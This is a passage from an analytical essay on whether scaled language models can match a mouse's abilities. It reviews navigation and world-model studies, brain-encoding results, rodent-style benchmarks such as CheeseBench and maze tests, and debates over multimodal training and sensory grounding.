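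So a model can fail a navigation test and still have a good map. But the models trained on efficient routes lacked one. By the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% to 17% of intersections in them. One of these models had 1.5 billion parameters, the same number as the random-wandering model, so its size was not the problem. It had about a third as much training data, which may explain part of the gap but probably not most of it.

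Othello shows the same pattern. When Li and colleagues trained their model on championship games instead of random ones, its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time, and Vafa and colleagues found that it failed immediately when they forced unusual moves. The championship set was much smaller, which may also have contributed to the difference. Still, both cases suggest that records of skilled, purposeful behaviour can be a poor way to learn how a place or a game works. Much human writing records such behaviour, whereas a mouse learns a new place by wandering around it.

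Another warning, from physics, is that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. When they trained it further to report the force on each planet, its answers followed a nonsensical law of gravity. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the model divided space into 7,000 unrelated tokens. Widening the model's internal representation hardly helped, but a few simple changes to its design and training led it to represent Newton's forces.

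### What brain recordings show

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) compared language models with brains directly in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*. They used brain scans of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. They ran the same stories through language models, fitted a linear formula to predict the signal in each small patch of cortex from the model's internal activity, and tested it on new stories. The predictions improved by about 15% as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Beyond that, they levelled off, possibly because the largest models had too many internal values to fit with the available scans. *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) found the same upward trend across 28 models.

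The improvement may not come from anything the models learned. A bigger model gives the formula more numbers to work with, and that alone can improve the fit. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) found that untrained models also fitted better as they got bigger. The advantage of trained models over untrained ones shrank with size, and on most datasets it disappeared at a few billion parameters. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion parameters match brain data about as well as models with 14 billion.

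*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied stricter tests to several sets of brain recordings. In all 146 final comparisons, controls such as random or time-shifted features could explain the apparent match between model and brain. The method did detect a match between repeated recordings of brains, so it was not too strict to find anything. *Lost in Translation* points out that several quite different kinds of network produce activity that correlates with the brain's, so a correlation does not show that a model works the way a brain does.

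Even if the match is real, it barely supports premise 2, because these recordings come from people listening to or reading language, and a mouse has no language areas.

Jacob Cannell argues that a language model and the language areas of the cortex perform mostly the same computations, because the task determines the solution. He therefore thinks scaling up GPT-3 alone is like scaling up the language cortex alone, and that neither would produce general intelligence. An opponent in the same online debate doubts the resemblance. He argues that if scientists had never thought of the network design that the visual cortex uses, they might find similar features in a cruder design and wrongly announce a match.

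### Is human writing a ceiling?

Critics also argue that text limits what a model of any size can learn. Text records what people knew and chose to write down, while a mouse's eyes and whiskers sense the world directly, including things that nobody has noticed. *Lost in Translation* adds that people learn by acting and exploring, whereas a language model does not choose its training data.

Even a model trained only to predict text could probably learn more than the people who wrote the text knew, because some text is close to raw data. To predict a weather station's log very well, for example, a model would have to know more about the weather than the person who recorded the readings.

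Reinforcement learning is a stronger reply. When a program can check the answers, a model can try things that no one has written and learn from the ones that work. The clearest example is in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, so this was not the model's work alone, but Claude had no human proof to copy.

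The objection is stronger if it means that a model can't learn what people leave out of their writing. Reinforcement learning can help here too, but only if the model gets feedback on its success from something other than text. This changes the training objective, so any improvement would not come from scale alone. In mathematics, a proof checker can provide the feedback with little computation and almost no mistakes. To learn to climb a stalk or carry a pup back to the nest, a model would need a body, or a simulation good enough to replace one.

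## How do language models do on tests designed for mice and rats?

Psychologists have been testing rats and mice in mazes and lever boxes for more than a century, and several research groups have now given versions of these tests to language models. The results bear more directly on premise 2 (that a language model already has some of a small brain's abilities) than brain scans of people listening to podcasts do, because mice do these tasks.

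CheeseBench, the set of nine rodent experiments in text form, covers the widest range. For each experiment, Bugaud of the Astera Institute estimated how often a trained rodent succeeds.

| Task | What the animal has to do | Rodent reference |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Find a platform hidden in a pool | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the escape hole among decoys | 80% |
| Star maze | Reach the goal arm by the correct path | 80% |
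| T-maze | Choose the correct arm at a fork | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Collect food from four of eight arms without going back to one | 70% |
| Delayed non-match to sample | See a sample, wait, then pick the option that differs from it | 80% |
| Operant chamber | Press the correct lever for a reward | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Cross to the other compartment at a warning signal, before a shock | 70% |
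| Place preference | Favour the chamber that came with a reward | 75% |

### One trial, step by step

Every model gets the same instructions for all nine tasks. Bugaud tells the model that it is in a behavioural experiment and should earn as much reward as possible, but he never tells it what earns a reward. He adds general advice, such as repeating actions that earned a reward and keeping track of position.

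In the radial arm maze, eight arms lead out from a centre and four of them contain a reward. A trial goes like this:

1. The program draws the maze in typed characters, with # for a wall and an arrow for the model's position and direction. It sends the model this drawing, the instructions, the last five drawings and sets of moves, and the model's own notes.
2. The model replies with a note of up to 500 characters and a list of up to eight moves. It can step forward, turn left, turn right or stay where it is.
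3. The program carries out the whole list, then sends a new drawing and the reward, if there was one. The model cannot change its mind halfway through the list.
4. This repeats until the model has all the rewards or has used 400 steps. Then the next trial begins.

Visiting the arms takes more than 20 steps, so the first steps can drop out of the prompt before the trial ends. A model that doesn't write down where it has been is likely to go back to an empty arm.

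The program can draw each task as a map from above, a cropped view centred on the model, or a rough first-person view built from text characters. For each task, the main scores use the display that gave the model its best result.

| Player | Average over the nine tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple trial-and-error program | 31.2% |
| Random moves | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open model | 68.0% |
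| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% |
| Rodent reference | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |

Anyone can download the parameters of an open model. The GPT and Claude models in the table are frontier models, whose developers sell access but do not release the parameters.

No open model scored above 10% in the radial arm maze, where rodents reach about 70%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90% and Opus 4.7 scored 100%, with the same instructions and 500-character limit for notes. So a transformer can keep track of where it has been, at least in text, and the architecture does not explain the open models' failure.

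The shuttle box gave the opposite result. One open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, escaped the shock in 95% of trials. The trial-and-error program, which keeps a table of which moves were rewarded in each situation and plans routes back to goals it has already found, escaped in every trial. Most frontier models escaped in only 10% to 40% of trials, and the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, escaped in 60%. Bugaud suspects that frontier models are slower to commit to a move when the rewards are noisy and then run out of time, since a trial lasts only 50 steps, but he leaves this for further study.

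Opus 4.7's results are therefore very uneven, despite its high average. It succeeded in at most half of its shuttle-box trials, so to reach 86.7% overall it must have averaged at least 90% on the tasks other than the shuttle box and the radial arm maze. Rodents are much more consistent, scoring 70% to 90% on every task. If a mouse-level model must do each task as well as a mouse, no frontier model in the table qualifies, even on CheeseBench.

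### Does scale close the gap?

Bugaud concludes that closing the remaining gaps will take some combination of scale, post-training and better interfaces, but his data give little support for scale. He tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba. In the original version of the experiment, he used only the map from above.

| Parameters | Best of three displays | Map from above only |
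|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.5% | 25.9% |
| 7 billion | 68.0% | 52.6% |
| 32 billion | 64.7% | 48.0% |
| 72 billion | 58.5% | 49.3% |

Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters helped a lot. Another tenfold increase did not help and may have hurt, although Bugaud says the differences among the three larger models with the map from above are within sampling error. Model family also matters. InternVL2.5-8B, slightly bigger than the best Qwen model, scored 38.6%, about the same as random moves.

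Most of the frontier models did better than any of these. Bugaud credits post-training with most of the difference, though outsiders cannot check this. GPT-4.1's result fits his view, since it is a commercial model from a leading laboratory and still scored lower than an open model with 7 billion parameters. But its score is very rough, because the cost limited him to three trials per task and display.

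*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) provides better evidence. Nine models each steered a simulated robot through three text mazes of 19 by 21 cells. The program showed them only the 5 by 5 cells around the robot, but it kept a map of the robot's position and every cell already revealed. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model trained in step-by-step reasoning, reached the goal on every attempt in all three mazes. Mistral-Large-Instruct, which is almost the same size as GPT-OSS-120B but lacks that training, succeeded on at most 23% of attempts in any maze.

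That pair is close to the comparison we want, but the models also differ in design, since only GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture of experts. Reasoning training doesn't guarantee success either. DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion parameters and learned to reason through reinforcement learning, reached 54% at best. GPT-5-mini always reached the goal in the easiest and hardest mazes but never in the middle one. Sandfuchs and colleagues conclude that training and the amount of reasoning before each move predict success better than parameter count does. They also consider it plausible that OpenAI's models had seen related tasks in training.

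These results don't rule out the possibility that scale alone could be enough. The largest Qwen model has 72 billion parameters, fewer than a mouse's neocortex has synapses, and none of these studies tested a model with several hundred billion parameters trained only on text prediction. The existing data give no reason to expect the curve to turn upwards again, though it might in larger models.

### How real is the lead over rodents?

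Taking the best of three displays makes models look better than they are, because the best result is partly luck. Frontier models other than GPT-4.1 had ten trials per task with each display. If a model's true success rate on a task is 70% with every display, its results will still vary around seven out of ten, and only the best of the three counts.

We can work out what this does on average. Let F(k) be the probability of k or fewer successes in ten trials. The probability that all three displays give k or fewer is F(k)³, so the average best result is

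10 − [F(0)³ + F(1)³ + … + F(9)³].

For a 70% success rate, F(6) = 0.350, F(7) = 0.617, F(8) = 0.851 and F(9) = 0.972. Their cubes are 0.043, 0.235, 0.616 and 0.918, and the smaller terms add almost nothing. The sum is about 1.8, which leaves 8.2 successes out of ten, so a model that really succeeds 70% of the time would score about 82%.

Open models typically had 50 trials per display, so luck raises their scores less, and the same 70% model would score about 75%. The scoring method therefore favours the frontier models. We shouldn't subtract 12 points from every average, though, because the bonus is smaller for tasks that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, and because a model may really read one display better than the others.

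The random player serves as a check because it ignores the drawing, so the choice of display cannot make any real difference to it. Yet it scores 32.1% with the map from above and 38.0% with the best of three displays.

Bugaud estimates that using only the map from above lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. For the open models, the published figures differ by 9 to 26 points. On his estimate, Opus 4.7 would score between 72% and 82%, which could be above or below the rodent reference. The other frontier models would all fall below it.

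The lead is also small in absolute terms. With ten trials on each of nine tasks, Opus 4.7's 86.7% amounts to 78 successes out of 90, compared with 71 for the rodent reference.

Results also vary between runs. Bugaud tried different settings on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that including only the most recent drawing in the prompt, instead of the last ten, raised its score from 26.7% to 57.0%. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its score from 46.7% to 31.9%. But the standard settings gave 31.1%, 45.9% and 46.7% in separate parts of this experiment, and 52.6% in the main comparison. Since one model's score can vary by more than 20 points under the same settings, a lead of eight points is weak evidence of a real difference.

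### Where the rodent figures come from

The rodent side of the comparison is even less certain. The learning curves that Bugaud used show measures such as how long a mouse swims before it finds the platform, so he had to estimate what share of trials would count as a success under his own pass-or-fail rule. He says the results are only accurate to within an order of magnitude.

Some of Bugaud's choices are debatable. The shuttle-box figure of 70% comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while rats that had not exercised reached about 53%. Using the lower number would reduce the rodent average from 78.9% to 77.0%. For five of the nine tasks, Bugaud gives the same percentages in his article and on the software's download page but cites different papers. For the delayed non-match task, he assumes 30 training sessions in the article and only three on the download page.

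The comparison favours the rodents in one way, because their scores come from the end of training, after several sessions, while a model's score includes its first attempts. But the models' training data very likely included descriptions of these famous experiments, and their instructions state that they are in one, while a mouse starts with neither advantage.

### What a text grid removes

The bigger problem is that the text versions leave out much of what makes these tasks hard for an animal.

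| Task | In the laboratory | In the text version |
|---|---|---|
| Water maze | The platform is out of sight | A symbol in the drawing marks the platform |
| Barnes maze | Light and noise make the animal want to escape | Each step costs points |
| Radial arm maze | Arms carry scent trails | There is no scent, and no explicit penalty for going back to an arm |
| Operant chamber | A hungry animal gets a food pellet | The model gets a number |
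| Shuttle box | A sound comes before an electric shock | Text comes before a negative number |

The water maze loses the most in CheeseBench's version. In the original task, a mouse has to remember where the platform is in relation to landmarks around the room, which is why neuroscientists use it to study spatial memory. In CheeseBench, a simple search program gets 100% by finding the platform's symbol in the drawing and working out a path to it. The language model also has to learn what the symbol means, but this is much less than the mouse has to learn.

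All nine tasks also lose their sensory and physical demands. A mouse in a T-maze has to feel its way along a wall and turn its body, whereas the model chooses "forward" and the program moves it exactly one cell, so it cannot slip or overshoot. The model also has no fear to overcome before leaving a corner.

Text also makes some tasks harder. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) compares mazes drawn as character grids with the same kind of maze written as a list of which cells connect. When asked to reason first, three of the four models tested were substantially more accurate with the list. Models may therefore fail some CheeseBench tasks because they can't read the drawing, a problem mice don't have. A text score overstates ability in some ways and understates it in others, and there is no obvious way to correct for this.

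### A labyrinth in the dark

A group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) avoided part of this problem by starting with mice in a real maze and then giving people and AI systems nearly the same information.

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues connected a mouse's cage to a dark labyrinth with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, and left the animal alone for seven hours. For ten thirsty mice, one dead end had a spout that gave a drop of water and then shut off for 90 seconds. Reaching the spout from the entrance takes six correct decisions in a row, each with three options, so a mouse choosing at random would succeed about once in 729 attempts.

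All ten mice found the water within 2,000 seconds. After about ten drinks, they usually took an efficient route. By late in the night, around 75% of their trips from the entrance were perfect, and the fastest took two seconds.

The mice did not depend on scent trails or other marks in the maze. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by rotating the maze 180 degrees for four trained mice, so that any scent would lead to the wrong place. Three went to the correct spout first, and the fourth made only one wrong visit before finding it. The mice did notice the change, since they visited the wrong place more often for an hour or more afterwards.

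At least five of the ten mice also improved suddenly. After half an hour of collecting water, one mouse began taking long direct routes to the spout from all over the maze five times as often as before, and the change took only a few minutes. Almost every mouse found its way home on the first try from as deep in the maze as it could go, usually by a different route from the one it took in.

The mice kept exploring after they knew where the water was, and even the thirsty ones spent 84% of their maze time exploring. They needed about 83 dead-end visits to see half of the maze's 64 dead ends, compared with about 139 for random turns and 32 for a perfect search. Most of this efficiency comes from simple habits that require no map, such as continuing forward and alternating left and right turns. Many language models follow much worse search patterns. In the mazes of Sandfuchs and colleagues,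 several kept moving up and to the right until they were stuck in a corner, sometimes for more than 100 steps. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, revealed only 35% of the easiest maze, while random moves revealed 54%.

Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a virtual copy of the labyrinth for *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* Human players could see only one and a half tiles ahead, to imitate a mouse feeling its way in the dark. In an hour they collected 16.4 rewards on average, while the mice had collected 18.6. People varied far more than mice did. Some followed the walls because they had learned to do so in other mazes, and this slowed them down.

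The researchers then tested OpenAI's language model o1-mini and a DQN, a small neural network that learns by reinforcement which move is worth most in each situation. At each step, the systems' only input was whether there was a wall, a reward or nothing in front, behind, to the left and to the right. Neither collected any rewards.

Next, the researchers also gave the system its coordinates and the direction it was facing, as a stand-in for a mouse's sense of how far it has walked and turned. The DQN now learned the best route, but only after 100,000 steps. People moved at 1.5 tiles a second, so if one step covers one tile, that is more than 18 hours of human walking. The language model collected a few rewards in 600 steps, still fewer than mice and people averaged over a similar stretch.

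The test was harsh on o1-mini because its prompt had to hold the full history of the maze and was full after 600 steps. At human speed, 600 steps take less than seven minutes, and people needed 6.4 minutes on average just to reach the reward on their first trip. So we know that o1-mini was slow to start, but not how well it would have done in a full hour. The run took about seven hours, or 42 seconds per step, and cost $15. The DQN finished its 100,000 steps in a minute on one graphics chip.

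The test without coordinates was also hard for the DQN. The maze is deliberately symmetrical, so many junctions look the same to a system that knows only what is next to it, and a standard DQN has little or no memory of earlier moves to help tell them apart. The language model could in principle have worked out its position from its list of moves, so its failure is more informative than the DQN's.

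In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, September 2026), the Caltech group tested mice in a reconfigurable three-dimensional labyrinth. Normal mice solved a complex route within a few rewards and then applied what they had learned to similar routes. Surprisingly, mutant mice with no neocortex or hippocampus could also do both, though they took longer, mainly because they explored less efficiently.

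The neocortex seemed the fairest part of the mouse brain to compare with a language model, but mice can learn a labyrinth without it, using other parts of the brain. This complicates the size comparison between models and mice, and makes it even less likely that o1-mini failed because it had too few parameters.

### Newer models in mazes they cannot see

o1-mini dates from 2024, and models have improved enormously since then. The nearest thing to a rerun with newer ones comes from Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*. The player has to find a key, open a treasure chest and leave through the only exit. The program gives the size of the maze and the starting position but never shows a map. After each move the model gets only a short message, for example that it tried to go right and hit a wall. Some mazes have rivers that carry the player along in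 an unknown direction, or pits that drop it somewhere else.

In mazes of 5 by 4 cells with both rivers and pits, random moves succeeded 3.2% of the time within 200 steps. None of the four smaller models that Potapov tested did better. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 30% of its runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about 40%. When Potapov had them write notes before each move, these rates rose to 60% and 70%. These numbers are approximate because they come from only a few runs.

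Potapov considers even this far below human performance, because he thinks half as many steps would be a reasonable limit for a person, but he doesn't report human scores for these mazes. He also argues that the models do not build a map internally, because they do better with notes. He may be right, but the gain could also come from the extra computation that writing notes gives a model before each move. A network can also contain an accurate map and still make wrong turns, as Beckmann and colleagues found with the taxi models.

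The maze studies suggest that models do worse when the program gives them less help. In CheeseBench, where one of the three displays is a full map, Opus 4.7 passed nearly every task except the shuttle box when only its best display counted. GPT-5 always reached the goal when the program marked its position and stored the map, though it took 48 steps in one maze where about 25 would have been enough. Without a map, even GPT-5.5 solved 20-cell mazes only about 30% of the time, or 60% when it wrote notes. A mouse in the dark has to track its position and remember the maze without help, in a maze with 127 junctions and dead ends.

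Newer models might close this gap too. OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra since Potapov's tests, in which GPT-5.5 already did much better than the smaller models. If the newer models succeed, that will be little evidence about scale alone, because they also have extensive post-training.

### Animal tests in three dimensions

Bugaud also showed open models pictures of the CheeseBench mazes instead of text. The scores fell, from 68.0% to 43.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but he blames this on the poor quality of his pictures. Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and coloured balls, is a better visual test. Its 900 tasks imitate psychology experiments on animals. The easiest level requires only going to a ball that stands for food. Harder ones require remembering a ball that has rolled out of sight or using a tool.

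Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40 of these tasks in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*. Each model received a picture of the scene, wrote out its reasoning, and replied with commands to, for example, turn 90 degrees or go forward ten units. The researchers compared the results with those of 59 children aged six to ten and the ten best entries from a 2019 competition, most of which used much smaller networks trained in the arena.

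The language models passed some tasks on the two easiest levels and only a few after that. They did not beat the top competition entries on any level, and the children did better throughout. Showing the models a worked example made no clear difference.

The controls caused some of the poor performance. The models got one new picture after each set of commands, so a model that turned all the way around could miss a ball it had passed during the turn. The models often lined up almost correctly but went just past the ball. The researchers also limited them to 30 sets of commands per task, and the models started each task afresh, while the children could learn from one task to the next. All three models are two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do in the same arena.

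The comparison is with children and trained programs, not with mice. Other work has compared mice directly with AI. In the predator-avoidance experiment in *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), for example, mice learned to avoid a threat after one encounter, while the AI systems, which were reinforcement learners rather than language models, typically needed several.

The same is true of the 2025 Mouse vs. AI competition, in which AI systems had to forage by sight under changing visual conditions. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that won the part testing robustness to these changes, scoring 95.4% with a vision network of only two layers. The team found that simpler networks coped better with the changes than deeper ones, so at least this mouse behaviour seems to require neither a large network nor any text.

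## What does training on images, video and sound add?

A mouse can't read, and everything it learns comes through its senses. The obvious way to give a language model sensory data is to train it on images, video and sound as well as text. This replaces the text-only claim with the other-data claim, that a transformer can match a mouse if it learns from more than text. Leading companies increasingly train their models this way but rarely publish the details, so the best evidence comes from smaller models that researchers have trained and compared publicly.

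### How a transformer takes in a picture

Inside a transformer, every token is a vector, which is a list of numbers. A multimodal model, one trained on images, video or sound as well as text, turns pictures into vectors too. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, used a simple method:

1. The program resizes the picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches.
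2. A patch has 196 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers. The model multiplies these by a table of parameters to get a vector as long as a text token's.
3. The 256 vectors join the vectors of the surrounding text in one sequence, and the transformer processes them together. A text token can draw only on what comes before it, but the patches of a picture can all draw on one another.

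These models produce only text, so they learn about pictures by predicting the words that go with them. One image takes up about a quarter of the thousand or so tokens that these models can handle at once. A second of audio takes up fewer, with 40 tokens per second in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026).

Many models have a vision encoder, a separate network that processes the picture before the transformer gets it. Shukor and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without an encoder, using the same compute, and the two designs did about equally well.

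Developers have usually added vision to a finished language model instead of training on everything from the start. This saves work at first. Shukor and colleagues took a language model trained on more than two trillion tokens of text, continued its training on a mixture of images and text, and compared it with a model trained from scratch. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions within 100 billion tokens, but it might need as many as a trillion to catch up on ordinary text.

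Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, gave every model the same total amount of training data and changed only when the captioned images began. These are the results for models with a billion parameters, where a lower loss means better prediction:

| When the images began | Loss on captions | Loss on text |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.966 | 3.026 |
| Late, mixed with some text | 0.903 | 3.159 |
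| After all the text | 0.871 | 5.854 |

Training on captions alone at the end made the model much worse at ordinary text. The model predicted captions better, but this advantage was 40% smaller than in models with 300 million parameters, and the model scored no better on questions about pictures. Han, Tong and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, that training on everything together from an early stage works better. They use the term "vision laziness" for the way models that get images late rely on what they learned from language. Such a model might call a banana yellow without using the picture.

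### What a mouse would need from it

Pictures contain information that people leave out of their writing. A small image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and nobody describes a ledge or a clump of grass in that much detail. A mouse needs this kind of detail about its surroundings for almost everything it does, but it gets much of it from its whiskers and sense of smell. The web has no collection of smells comparable to its billions of captioned photographs.

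A model trained on captioned pictures can also link words to things, such as the word "cheese" to what cheese looks like, which would help a robot follow instructions. A mouse has no words, so it doesn't need this link, but something in its brain must keep track of the actual hole in the wall and the actual owl, and change when the owl moves.

A mouse also senses the world continuously, and what it senses next depends on what it has just done. Stored images provide neither of these. Video shows change over time, but a model trained on it can't choose where to look, and the frames can be too far apart to capture fast behavior. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained their models on video at one frame per second. The fastest mouse in the Caltech labyrinth ran from the entrance to the water in two seconds, which would fill only two or three frames at that rate.

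A language model might get the missing information without having any senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) points out that a developer could write out image files as text and train a language model on that. He expects that a powerful enough model trained this way would do about as well on written tasks as one trained on the images themselves. He also notes that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image training on exams such as those for law school, and the scores were nearly the same. Law exams are a poor test of what sight adds, but CheeseBench's typed mazes showed no clearer benefit, and in one pair of models the one with a vision component scored lower.

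### Does a mind need senses?

Philosophers disagreed about whether thought depends on the senses long before AI. Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses, while Descartes thought that a pure intellect could do without them. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad brought the question into AI with what he called the symbol grounding problem, which is how a symbol such as "RED" can mean anything to a computer that handles symbols according to rules. His answer was that the symbol must have a causal connection to the environment through the senses, which for "RED" means seeing red.

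In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models, using a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it intercepts the messages and pretends to be one of the two people. Its small talk is convincing, but then the other person meets an angry bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never connected the words with bears or sticks, so it can't give useful advice.

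A current chatbot would give sensible advice about the bear. But it has read far more about bears than the octopus could ever overhear, so its good advice doesn't settle whether words mean anything to it. For predicting what AI will be able to do, the story is mainly a warning about situations nobody has written about.

Chalmers reduces this kind of argument to two premises, that language models have no senses and that genuine thought requires senses. He rejects the second by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that has never sensed anything and has no mental images. It seems conceivable that such a being could do arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers holds that we should take whatever is conceivable to be possible unless we find a specific reason it isn't.

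Chalmers considers five candidates for such a reason, including the theories that all concepts are made partly of sensory experience and that all thinking involves the body. He finds a weak version of each plausible and a strong version doubtful. For instance, the concept of red may well be partly sensory, but the concept of two probably isn't. A pure thinker is ruled out only if the strong version of one of these theories is true. Chalmers admits that his arguments are quick and that someone could still discover a hidden link between thought and sensation.

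Unlike a pure thinker, a language model receives text. Chalmers argues that this would let a thinking system refer to Barack Obama or to water, just as people refer to things they have only read about. He doesn't claim that language models think, only that a lack of senses isn't enough to show that they don't.

Even if Chalmers is completely right, his argument gives little support to the claim that a language model can match a mouse. He says a pure thinker would lack a full grasp of colours and sounds, of walking, of how to ride a bicycle, of "this" and "that" as applied to things in view, and perhaps of space as we experience it. Text fills few of these gaps, and a mouse depends on seeing, hearing, walking and knowing where things are.

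Chalmers makes one point that supports the defenders of language models. He writes that the resemblance between text-trained and sensory maps of colour and space extends to actions, and that researchers have adapted a text model's representations to control a body with only brief further training. If that holds for skilled movement, a text model would already have most of the preparation it needs to use a body. In his essay on machine consciousness, Chalmers also answers the grounding objection more directly by saying that developers can connect a language model to a camera or a robot, as they do with vision-language-action models.

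*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* defines intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. Prediction doesn't need grounding, as language models have shown. The other three do, because a system can't prefer one state to another, or find out what its actions cause, unless something outside its symbols responds consistently. A digital environment can provide those responses, as in the paper's example of a program that has to earn money online. The program tries different ways of selling its work, finds out which ones pay, and does more of those.

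By this standard, a model that has only watched videos still falls short, since nothing it does changes the video. The paper also concedes that physical intuition may require a body, but argues that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That may be a fair reply about intelligence in general, but matching a mouse does require physical intuition, because a mouse needs it to jump a gap.

### Do models' concepts resemble people's?

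Psychologists can test part of this dispute by asking people and models how strongly they associate a word with sight, sound, movement and so on. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 models a questionnaire that people had already answered about 751 English nouns. It covers 14 kinds of association, each rated from 1 to 7. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ratings and people's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

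Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average of 0.76. The researchers estimate that two groups of people would reach about 0.87 with each other. The results for different sizes of the same open models are more interesting:

| Model | Parameters | Sensory ratings | Motor ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | −0.09 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | −0.16 | 0.53 |
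| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.81 | 0.38 |

Sensory ratings improved greatly with model size, while motor ratings rose slightly in one family and fell in the other two. Some of the strongest commercial models did very poorly on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 0.88 on the senses and 0.12 on movement. The motor score comes from a single question, about self-motion, while the sensory score averages five. If models interpret the self-motion question differently from people, that could explain some of the difference.

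Images don't seem to explain the sensory improvement. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which has no vision, scored 0.81 on the senses, while the same-size version with vision scored 0.30. Chlapanis and colleagues warn that the two may differ in other parts of their training. They also cite a 2021 study by Pezzelle and colleagues in which training on images did bring models closer to people on pairs of concrete words, though hardly at all on abstract ones.

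In another experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models 293 abstract nouns and asked them to list whatever properties came to mind. The models listed more words that merely go together in language, and fewer feelings and other inner states, than people did. No model's correlation with people was above 0.38, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people. Neither bigger models nor models with vision did better. So models can often identify how strongly a word relates to emotion when asked, but they bring up emotion unprompted less often than people do.

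The low ratings may understate what the models have learned. In two sizes of Gemma 3, the researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked people's sensory ratings more closely than the models' own answers did.

None of this measures what a mouse is good at. Rating how much a word has to do with movement doesn't test the ability to move, and someone who has never danced can correctly give "waltz" a high rating. A mouse couldn't answer any item on the questionnaire. The sensory results do weaken the claim that models can't learn anything about the senses from text, since bigger text models came to agree with people about which things have a colour, a taste or a texture. But knowing that a food has these properties won't help a model find it.

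### When images help and when they get in the way

Adding images to a model's training could make it better at text, or it could use up parameters needed for text. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) defined these outcomes precisely in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. Two kinds of data compete if one model trained on both does worse than two separate models, each trained on the same amount of one kind. If the combined model does better, there is synergy. The point where the two effects cancel out is the "competition barrier". Their formula predicted how large a model would have to be to cross it, and the model they trained on speech and text to test this prediction did cross it.

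Khandelwal and colleagues have a more detailed formula, based on 268 training runs with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. It extends the standard scaling law. For a model trained on text and images, without repeating any data, the loss on text is

L = E + A/(N × e^(cs))^α + B/(D × e^(vs))^β

N is again the number of parameters, but D counts only the text tokens, and s is the share of all training tokens that come from images. The number c describes how images affect the parameters available for text, and v describes how they affect how much the model learns from its text. Khandelwal and colleagues found c = −0.46 and v = −0.558, and the negative signs mean that images reduce both.

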